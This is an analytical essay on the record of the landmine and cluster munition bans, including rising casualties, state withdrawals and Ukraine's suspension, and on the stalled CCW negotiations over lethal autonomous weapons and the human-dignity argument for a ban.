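Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, gives 7,093 casualties for 2020, about 5,500 for 2021 and about 4,700 for 2022, with increases every year since. From these figures alone, the mine ban would seem to have achieved nothing since 2020.

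But the total covers many weapons besides the factory-made mines that armies once stockpiled. Improvised mines caused the most casualties in 2024, at 2,077. Manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011, so the ban's supporters can't attribute the whole problem to improvised mines.

Half of the casualties in 2025 occurred in two countries outside the treaty, Myanmar with 1,891 and Syria with 1,602. News reports such as the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) correctly attributed the high total to both countries, but Myanmar did not contribute to the latest increase. Its count fell from 2,029 in 2024, while Syria's rose by 587, out of a worldwide increase of 650, as people went home after the fall of the Assad government and walked into mines that were already there. A ban on new mines cannot prevent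 such casualties for years, because they depend on how quickly somebody clears the old ones.

Cluster munition casualties are even more concentrated. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024. Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which is party to the treaty, caused 946 of them. Leftover submunitions caused the other 117.

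Most of the harm from landmines and cluster munitions now happens outside the treaties. This could be because the treaties restrain their members, or because the countries that joined were the least likely to fight with these weapons.

### Did the mine ban change states that stayed out?

Adam Bower, a political scientist, argues that the mine ban treaty worked without the great powers. His book *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) takes the treaty and the International Criminal Court as its two main cases. In Bower's account, a treaty that most states accept changes what governments expect of one another, even if the strongest states refuse to join. Because a government outside the treaty still cares about its allies and its reputation, it may adopt parts of the ban without signing, or feel obliged to justify itself when it does not. Offering a justification concedes that using mines needs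 an excuse.

His evidence is what countries outside the treaty did and how they explained it. The open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, fewer governments laid them, and several that would not join still endorsed the goal of a ban. The United States is the most important example because it had the power to ignore the treaty and a stated military reason to do so, the defence of South Korea. Yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines in the decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and its policy moved closer to the treaty's rules.

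The United States refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty but later copied one of its central clauses into national policy. In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to export anti-personnel mines and, outside the Korean Peninsula, not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to do what the treaty forbids. The quoted words come from the treaty. The United States was also among the three largest donors to mine clearance in 2024.

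Some of the other evidence that the treaties influence non-parties is weaker. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-parties, voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster munition convention, but such votes commit a state to very little. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all voted for the equivalent resolution on mines, and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, before they decided to leave the mine treaty.

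The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. Bower's supporters could answer that the treaty helped keep the moratorium in place for the next 32 years. That may be right, but part of the credit would still belong to the campaign and to Congress, which had already acted without a treaty.

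The production figures for cluster munitions are harder to reconcile with the argument that stigma changed non-parties' conduct. If it had changed their conduct much, more of them should have formally given up production, but only Argentina did.

### The selection objection

Critics of such treaties argue that members have a good record because governments join bans on weapons they hardly need. Both Koreas, India, Pakistan, Israel, Russia and China chose to stay out of the Mine Ban Treaty, and each had a tense border or a large army that planned to use mines. On this view, most of the 55 million destroyed mines had already become useless to their owners.

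Statements by several parties' armed forces support this. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces wrote that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a "critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that much more efficient and modern weapons could achieve the same effect or a stronger one. If mines mattered so little to two countries that border Russia, Portugal and New Zealand probably sacrificed nothing by giving them up.

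But the Finnish statement also suggests that low need for mines can be a result of treaty membership as well as a reason for it. It said that the forces had adapted their operations to existing agreements and restrictions. An army that may not use mines has to plan without them, and after some years it may honestly report that it does not need them.

We could tell the two explanations apart by looking at a state whose need for the weapon rose sharply after it joined the treaty. If the treaty restrains the state, we would expect it to fight without the weapon or pay for a substitute, at least for some time. If the treaty merely recorded a lack of interest, we would expect the state to cheat or leave as soon as its interest returned. For non-parties, strong evidence of the treaty's influence would be a change in behavior that came after the treaty and did not extend to comparable weapons that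 no treaty covers. Internal papers showing that ministers refused officers' requests for mines because they expected criticism would be stronger still.

Britain passed part of this test in 2008, when it gave up cluster munitions that its negotiators had been defending. But it did not face an invasion, and some of its former generals also wanted to get rid of the weapons.

### Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine increased the need for these weapons, which had not happened in Britain's case. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both landmines and cluster munitions extensively since February 2022, despite any stigma the treaties created. North Korea appears to have supplied Russia with cluster munitions, since North Korean ones turned up in Ukraine in 2025.

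Ukraine is a party to the Mine Ban Treaty but never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so its use of cluster munitions does not violate that convention. The United States, a party to neither treaty, began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) counts at least seven such transfers up to October 2024.

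The United States took longer to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. The Biden administration announced the first transfer on 20 November 2024, about 16 months after the first cluster munitions and almost three years into the war, and announced another on 2 December. A State Department spokesperson acknowledged that the United States had been sending anti-tank mines for some time but had never before sent anti-personnel ones. The delay is consistent with Bower's argument, since the more widely accepted ban held longer. Washington's own 2022 promise on mines is also consistent with it. But Ukraine's military needs changed during the delay too, and a 16-month gap proves little by itself. The administration broke its promise less than two and a half years after making it.

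American restraint has weakened further since then. The Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmines in 2025. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes the latest *Landmine Monitor* on images suggesting that US aircraft may have dropped anti-vehicle mines from the Gator system in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but Gator canisters normally carry anti-personnel mines too, which may be why the Monitor lists the United States as a "possible" user. In December 2025 the United States voted against the annual UN resolution on cluster munitions for the first time. Only Russia also voted against it. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

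Bower's best example therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2017. American policy moved towards the treaty for many years, but a later administration could move it back without breaking any international commitment, because the United States had made none.

Ukraine is the clearest failure among the parties. ICBL-CMC reported growing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, though the scale was unclear. A year later, its researchers concluded that Ukraine was using and producing anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

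On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty. *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that Ukraine claims a right to suspend its obligations in wartime and that the Monitor's researchers deny such a right exists. The researchers' reading seems better, because parties promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" and the text contains no provision for suspension. The treaty does let a party withdraw with six months' notice, but a party that is at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. That rule would be pointless if a party at war could suspend the treaty.

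The suspension shows that the Ukrainian government took the treaty seriously enough to want a legal excuse, but this does not make the mines less dangerous to civilians.

### The withdrawals

No state had left either treaty until Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuanian ministers had argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out effective weapons. At least 47 countries condemned the decision to withdraw.

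Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that they wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April. All five parliaments approved withdrawal, and each government then notified the United Nations.

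| Left the Mine Ban Treaty on | State | Gave notice on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 |
| 10 January 2026 | Finland | 10 July 2025 |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland | 20 August 2025 |

In a statement from The Monitor (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaigns against both weapons, blamed Lithuania's first exit for encouraging the others and warned of a "wider domino effect". The order of events fits her view, but all five governments were also responding to Russia and would probably have had the same debate without Lithuania's example.

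It is less clear that the withdrawing states needed the mines. Latvia's armed forces assessed whether to leave the treaty in January 2024 and advised against it. In December 2024 the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw, but three months later Estonia's defence minister recommended withdrawal. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine throughout, so military need is unlikely to have changed suddenly. Gabelnick thinks the governments wanted to show voters that they were doing something. She is not neutral, but the earlier military advice supports her view.

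The exit clause may have encouraged withdrawals. A party at war cannot complete a withdrawal, so a government that fears an invasion has a reason to leave during peacetime, even if it has no immediate plan to lay mines. The Finnish prime minister gave a similar reason when he announced his country's decision, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but that leaving would let it prepare for changes in a "more versatile way".

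Plans to rearm soon followed. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number that all parties to the treaty have destroyed since it began. Polish officials have talked of laying the mines along the country's borders and exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028.

Other parties responded weakly to the five withdrawals. At least 22 of them, along with the African Group, expressed concern, and ICBL-CMC called the reaction "relatively muted". The weak response matters for Bower's argument because stigma works only if other governments impose some penalty. Germany, Canada and Britain expressed regret, but they had little wish to punish NATO allies worried about Russia.

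### Does the norm fail under threat?

On the pessimistic reading, the mine ban held only as long as its members felt safe. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and five of them have left the treaty. Norway has stayed, but it helped lead the original campaign and would have found leaving unusually embarrassing. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia, has tried to suspend the treaty. Restraint failed in the part of Europe where giving up mines carried the greatest military risk, as the selection objection predicts.

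Supporters of the mine treaty point to its membership. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) put the number of parties at 162 in November 2026, after the five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession. The other 161 states that belonged a year earlier had all stayed. Gabelnick said the withdrawals and new production "do not define the treaty". The Convention on Cluster Munitions lost Lithuania but gained Vanuatu in September 2025, and has 112 parties.

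The Marshall Islands ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in March 2025 and Tonga joined that June, the first additions since 2017, but neither was likely to use mines. Lebanon's accession is more significant because the country has long suffered from mines and joined during a conflict. Libnanews' *Anti-personnel mines* (2026) reports that Lebanon deposited its accession on 1 May 2026 and that the treaty entered into force for it on 1 November. Lebanon now has four years to destroy any stocks and until November 2036 to clear its mined areas. To meet the clearance deadline, it would have to release about 0.8 square kilometres of land a year, but it released 0.22 in 2025.

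The member count also overstates how many countries have been tested, because most of the 162 have no neighbour likely to invade. Their continued membership is weak evidence of what they would do under threat. Thailand's 2025 border conflict with Cambodia is better evidence. Thailand used cluster munitions, which it had never renounced, while publicly accusing Cambodia of using mines, which both countries had renounced. One conflict is not proof, but it suggests that a promise can affect which weapons a government is willing to use openly, even during fighting.

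The pessimistic reading is closer to the truth about states that fear invasion, and the optimistic reading is closer for nearly all other states. The pessimists tend to overlook how long the treaties' physical effects last. Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), an official paper for that treaty's review conference, treats Lithuania's withdrawal as an exercise of its sovereignty, and no treaty of this kind is likely to prevent such exits. But a government that destroyed its mines and let its factories close does not get them back by withdrawing. Finland has been legally free to make anti-personnel mines since January 2026, and it expects to start in 2028. Destroying stocks and closing production lines are the parts of the two treaties most worth repeating, because they delay rearmament even after a government changes its mind.

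## Why is the autonomous weapons campaign still in the consensus forum?

Canada hosted its first conference on a landmine ban five months after CCW members had settled for weak rules on mines. Norway announced its conference on cluster munitions as the 2006 CCW review conference was ending. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have been far more patient. They have campaigned since 2013, and the CCW review conferences in 2021 and 2026 both ended without a mandate to negotiate the treaty they want. The talks in Geneva will now run until 2028.

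### From the first meetings to the first refusal

Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 300 organizations, has demanded binding rules since 2013, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. CCW parties took up the subject that year, agreeing to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings between 2014 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then created the GGE, a more formal body, which began work in 2017. Because governments had acted so early, campaigners could not complain that CCW parties were ignoring them.

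In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They are not binding and mostly restate what governments already accepted, namely that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people stay responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Campaigners and many governments wanted the next review conference, in December 2021, to open treaty negotiations. States including Russia, India and the United States objected. The conference instead told the GGE to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus. The group met for ten days in 2022, according to its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The situation closely resembled November 2006, but this time no government invited the others to a treaty conference.

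Some governments have organized meetings outside the consensus forum. Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and called for negotiations on a binding treaty. More than 140 states attended Austria's meeting in Vienna in April 2024, nearly three times as many as had come to Oslo in 2007. But unlike the hosts in Ottawa and Oslo, neither Costa Rica nor Austria asked its guests to commit to finishing a treaty by a fixed date.

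In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. That November, CCW parties decided to continue the GGE's work, giving it until the 2026 review conference to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). The group's Dutch chair called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech (Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments that wanted a treaty could treat the text as a first draft, while opponents could treat it as guidance.

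In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Two months later, the CCW's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that delegates skipped the general debate.

### What 163 states voted for

The UN General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all member states, votes on each draft resolution in the autumn. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, and the totals differ partly because attendance differs.

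| First Committee vote | For, against, abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | A report by the secretary-general on states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 6 November 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | That CCW parties work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 29 October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

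In the General Assembly plenary, 152 states voted for the first resolution on 22 December 2023 and 166 for the second on 2 December 2024. The Assembly adopted the 2025 text as resolution 80/57. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the 2025 and 2026 drafts in committee. The only other states to vote against the draft in October 2026 were Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

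Campaigners and the ICRC often cite the 163 votes of 2026, but the text put to the vote made a modest request. In its main clause, quoted by Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, states call for negotiations in the CCW on an instrument that need not be binding. One objection can stop negotiations there. (Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.) In the similarly cautious 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly merely noted Guterres's calls for a binding instrument.

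A vote for the 2026 text was therefore not a vote to leave the CCW, or even necessarily a vote for a treaty. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states that voted for the text were asking a body in which they have no say to negotiate on their behalf.

### The September text

According to the United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Many reports give the date as 5 September, when the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported his announcement and an ICRC warning about the unconstrained development and use of these weapons.

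日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), in Japanese, gives the most detailed account of the report's contents. Under the report, a system does not count as a lethal autonomous weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The report keeps the December draft's limits on targets, duration and area. Its measures for states include keeping the weapons under a responsible human command and, where feasible, making it possible to halt or disable them. Other measures address biased data and "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a machine too much. The report also repeats the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, which the parties first endorsed seven years earlier.

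The report contains no agreed ban that goes beyond existing law. The ICRC complained that the group could not settle the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only reaffirmed general principles of IHL. The ICRC said a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but did not make it into the final text. The group also did not agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened provisions that most others supported. One person familiar with the talks described this to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

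In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A clause that had been provisionally agreed for three years could therefore still be dropped on the last day if one delegation refused to adopt the rest of the text unless that clause was removed.

### Proposals for the Review Conference

Supporters treated the September text as a starting point. By mid-October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed that the CCW negotiate a new protocol in 2027. Their proposal listed no specific prohibitions. In a later working paper, they argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of discussing them again.

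Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version on 23 October. The United States set out its own plan in a working paper of 4 November. It argued that states could update a non-binding document more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
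|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of open legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the American plan, the experts would have reported to the next review conference, in 2031.

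At first, Russia fought mainly over procedure. Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from using it to denounce the war in Ukraine. The EU attends as an observer, and Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers speak.

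### How "negotiate a protocol" became "elaborate an instrument"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a video message from Guterres, who asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Russia objected to the agenda the same day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. They still discussed a mandate.

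Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Schialer's proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 began the week with the backing of a clear majority, and that about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which the Oslo core group had kept out of its drafts. Some delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". The draft also suggested that the new text would mostly clarify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

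On Friday afternoon a new draft appeared in the closed meeting, this time for a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed sure what that was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. During the night the majority retreated to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". It then dropped the presumption.

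At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The diplomats announced the deal an hour later, according to WUWM's *Killer robots*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

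The final document instructs the GGE to work out an instrument by consensus, again without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The group will consider how IHL applies to these weapons, what would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the 2028 meeting of parties, the group must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties budgeted $348,700 for ten days of meetings and approved one extra staff member.

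The deadline matches Schialer's proposal, and the number of meeting days matches the American one. Neither side got its way on whether the instrument would be legally binding. Leaving that open suits a government that opposes a treaty, because the GGE must also adopt its recommendation by consensus. Still, the GGE now has to write an instrument, whereas its previous task was to list the elements of one.

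Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A News also reported her saying that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

### Who opposed binding rules?

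Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in the headline. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying the Guardian, reported that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and bad faith but thought the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus. Both accounts can be right about the United States, because it did not want a binding treaty but didn't have to block one itself while Russia was doing so.

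The positions of several other states are less clear. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. It then lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea as opponents of binding law. Four of those six are European or NATO states, so the two statements contradict each other as written.

In its May 2024 submission to the United Nations, quoted by 日本時事新聞, the Japanese government asked for effective rules rather than legally binding provisions. France joined a statement by 50 countries on 22 October 2026 that called human control over the use of force "urgent". This does not show that France supported a protocol, because a government can want human control and still prefer a voluntary text.

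China seems not to have committed itself. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that Beijing is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Its abstention in October fits that description better than either support or opposition does. The decisive bargaining took place in private, where a government could resist a binding text without explaining itself publicly.

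### Why nobody left

Most of the states that led the Oslo Process were active again, so a lack of states willing to lead seems unlikely to be the reason. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven members of the Oslo core group, co-sponsored the 2026 protocol proposal. The other three members were Norway, Peru and the Holy See. Norway asked the First Committee for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", Schialer is Peruvian, and Pope Leo XIV backed the ICRC's call for states to draft binding rules within a year.

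But these governments chose to lead inside the CCW, and some held official roles there. The Netherlands, a member of the Ottawa core group, chaired the GGE for three years. Switzerland, also in the core group, presided over the Review Conference. A government whose ambassador is trying to broker a deal can hardly plan in public for the talks to fail. Norway didn't have this problem in 2006, when its diplomats arrived expecting the CCW to fail.

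Supporters' wish to keep the military powers in the talks explains more, particularly about the last night. Supporters gave up the protocol, then its presumed binding force, and finally the prohibitions to bring Russia and the United States along. Consensus gave each supporting state a veto too, so any of them could have refused the final wording and let the GGE's mandate lapse. No state did, although Stop Killer Robots had recommended something close to this in October, when it called a mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

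Japan has given the clearest reasons for staying. It argued in its 2024 submission that rules need consensus to be effective in a severe security environment, and that states with advanced technology must take part. But these reasons cannot explain why the seven sponsors stayed, since they proposed a timetable that the United States and Russia were almost certain to refuse. They may have stayed because they needed governments like Japan's, which would be reluctant to leave the CCW with them before it had clearly failed.

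The presence of the military powers may also matter less than it seems, because Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then decline to join it. By May 2026, only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined even the ban on blinding lasers.

Supporters probably stayed in Geneva after 2023 mainly because the talks were making progress, though slowly. Each mandate went slightly further than the last, from "possible measures" to elements of an instrument and then to the instrument itself, and each had an end date that made it reasonable to wait. Canada and Norway had much less prospect of progress in the consensus forum when they invited states to negotiate the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside it.

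This explanation does not fit well with what happened in 2021, when supporters accepted ten days of discussion on "possible measures". That was hardly a better offer than the one Norway had walked away from. Supporters may also have been wrong to wait for the CCW to act before starting a separate process, since the CCW agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions only after the Oslo Process had begun to compete with it. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have never faced a competing process.

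Supporters of a treaty wrote the General Assembly resolutions that kept sending the work back to the CCW. UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had 21 sponsors, including six of the seven states that later proposed the protocol. The Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. The resolutions therefore seem to record the decision to stay in the CCW more than they caused it. Deferring to the CCW also helped attract votes, because a government unsure about a treaty could support a resolution that left every decision to a body where any member has a veto.

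Campaigners mostly supported this approach, although Human Rights Watch had been recommending the Ottawa and Oslo model since 2022. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to seek a CCW protocol first and mentioned a procedural alternative in case they could not agree on a mandate by consensus. In November governments agreed on a mandate, but without the promise of a protocol, so the alternative, which was meant for deadlock, did not quite apply.

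Belgium, one of the seven, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. Within hours of the conference's end, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to go elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times and WUWM reports on the outcome did not mention any government announcing its own conference, as Norway had in 2006.

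The GGE's next session starts on 1 March 2027. A government that wants a separate process can still attend, as most CCW members attended both sets of talks on cluster munitions in 2007. If supporters wait for the 2028 report instead, Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

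## Which conditions differ for autonomous weapons?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may have been slow to leave the CCW partly because of the weapon they want to ban. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer warned that the campaign against autonomous weapons had borrowed its main argument, that the weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants, from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Mines will never be able to make this distinction, but better sensors and software might allow some autonomous weapons to do so. Rosert and Sauer, who want a ban themselves, worried that the campaign would then lose its main argument.

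The weapons also differ in other ways that affect how easily governments can ban them:

| Condition | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban covers | A type of object | A type of object, with technical exclusions | A function that many weapons can have |
| Visible victims | Survivors with characteristic injuries | Survivors, and duds that surveyors can map | Few that anyone can attribute to autonomy |
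| Danger to civilians | The victim sets off the weapon | Wide scatter and duds | Depends on the target and the place |
| Promised technical fix | Self-destructing mines | Self-destructing submunitions | Better target recognition |
| Substitutes | Fences, sensors, direct fire | Single-warhead and guided shells | Remote control, if the link holds and there are enough pilots |
| Great powers | China, India and Russia stayed away; the United States sought exceptions | The United States, Russia and China stayed away | The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules |
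| Middle powers | Canada led; most US allies joined | Norway led; Britain, France and Germany accepted a ban | Seven states lead; Britain, France and Germany reportedly resist binding law |

### A function instead of an object

Landmines are objects that inspectors can count and engineers can blow up, whereas autonomy is a function that manufacturers can add to a drone, a gun turret or a torpedo. Crews may be able to switch it on or off between missions. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a pilot's approval to attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons therefore has no obvious set of things to ban, and a broad definition would also cover the defensive guns that navies have used on ships for decades.

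The category of cluster munitions was also unclear at first. Governments argued for more than a year about which ones to ban, then defined the category broadly and excluded a few weapons that met a list of technical conditions. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, ban those that target people, and let armies use the rest against tanks or warships. The ICRC has proposed roughly this. The lack of a clearly defined category makes a treaty harder to draft, but not impossible.

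Checking compliance is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons than for cluster munitions. The exclusions in the cluster munition treaty depend partly on the number and weight of the submunitions, which anyone with access to the weapon can verify. Whether a drone needs approval before it fires may depend on software that its owner can change overnight.

For the same reason, a treaty on autonomy would lack one of the most useful effects of the two earlier treaties, which is that a state that leaves needs time to rearm. An army that had removed autonomous functions from its drones could restore them with a software update.

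### Few victims to point to

War surgeons could recognize a mine injury. Hospital records showed how many people mines injured and where, and campaigners published photographs of survivors alongside the figures. Survivors of cluster munitions argued their own case to ambassadors in Dublin.

Autonomous weapons do not cause a distinctive kind of injury. A drone's explosive does the same damage whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack, so a campaigner who meets the survivor of a drone strike may never learn whether the weapon was autonomous.

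Drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to a UN figure cited by WUWM. But the same report describes the drones killing civilians in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely. If so, people decided on those attacks, and human control did not protect the victims. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave such drones legal. Campaigners can use these deaths to show how dangerous drones are, but the deaths provide little evidence of what would change if software made the decisions instead.

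### Human dignity and human control

Under IHL a weapon is indiscriminate if an army cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot confine its effects to military targets. A mine that stays active for decades after a war clearly has effects that nobody can confine. The case against autonomous weapons is less clear because it depends largely on how an army uses them. A weapon that searches for warships in the open sea may comply with the rule, while one that uses similar software to search for armed men in a town may not. Campaigners can argue that the second use is unlawful, but that would not make every autonomous weapon unlawful.

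Rosert and Sauer doubt that current or foreseeable computers can distinguish civilians from combatants, because whether somebody is a civilian depends on social context and value judgments. But they object to basing the case against autonomous weapons on that doubt. That argument draws campaigners into hypothetical disputes about future software, and it could lead to a treaty that merely keeps the weapons away from places with civilians. It also implies that killing soldiers with them is acceptable as long as no civilian gets hurt.

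They propose to argue from human dignity instead. On this view, a weapon that selects and kills a person treats that person as a data point, because a machine cannot understand what taking a life means. People must therefore make every decision to kill. The argument covers soldiers as well as civilians, and making the weapon more accurate does not answer it. It leads to a demand for human control over every use of force. A rule requiring such control also avoids some of the trouble with categorizing weapons, since it applies whatever the weapon looks like.

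An obvious objection is that the victim is dead either way. Rosert and Sauer reply that a death without a human decision behind it is arbitrary, and that a society in which people no longer bear responsibility for killing may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. Their point about society seems stronger than the one about the victim. Artillery gunners usually don't see the soldiers they kill, and it is hard to say why killing a soldier this way shows him more respect than letting a drone select him as a target.

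They could answer that the gunners at least decided to attack, but the officer who activates an autonomous weapon also makes a decision, perhaps that it may attack any armoured vehicle in a certain valley for the next hour. Negotiators have been arguing about whether this is enough of a decision under the heading of human control, so appealing to dignity does not settle the question.

The dignity argument also does not fully fit the ICRC's proposals, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that target tanks. If a machine must never decide to kill, a tank's crew should get the same protection as the infantry beside it. The distinction makes sense if the main worry is hitting civilians, because tank crews are rarely civilians. The ICRC's proposals therefore rely heavily on the civilian-protection argument, which Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to treat as secondary.

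They also had a tactical reason. They expected a moral argument to work better than a legal one because the public's dislike of these weapons is mostly a gut reaction. They cite a 2013 poll in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and a 2018 poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Both polls predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and neither measured what people would give up to avoid these weapons.

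Campaigners and their allies have largely taken this advice, or reached the same view independently. In their 2023 appeal, quoted in Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told WUWM in November 2026 that the ethical problem is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Human Rights Watch includes dignity among its objections, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) urged states to keep every element of the draft related to meaningful human control. None of them has dropped the argument about civilians, which is easier to explain.

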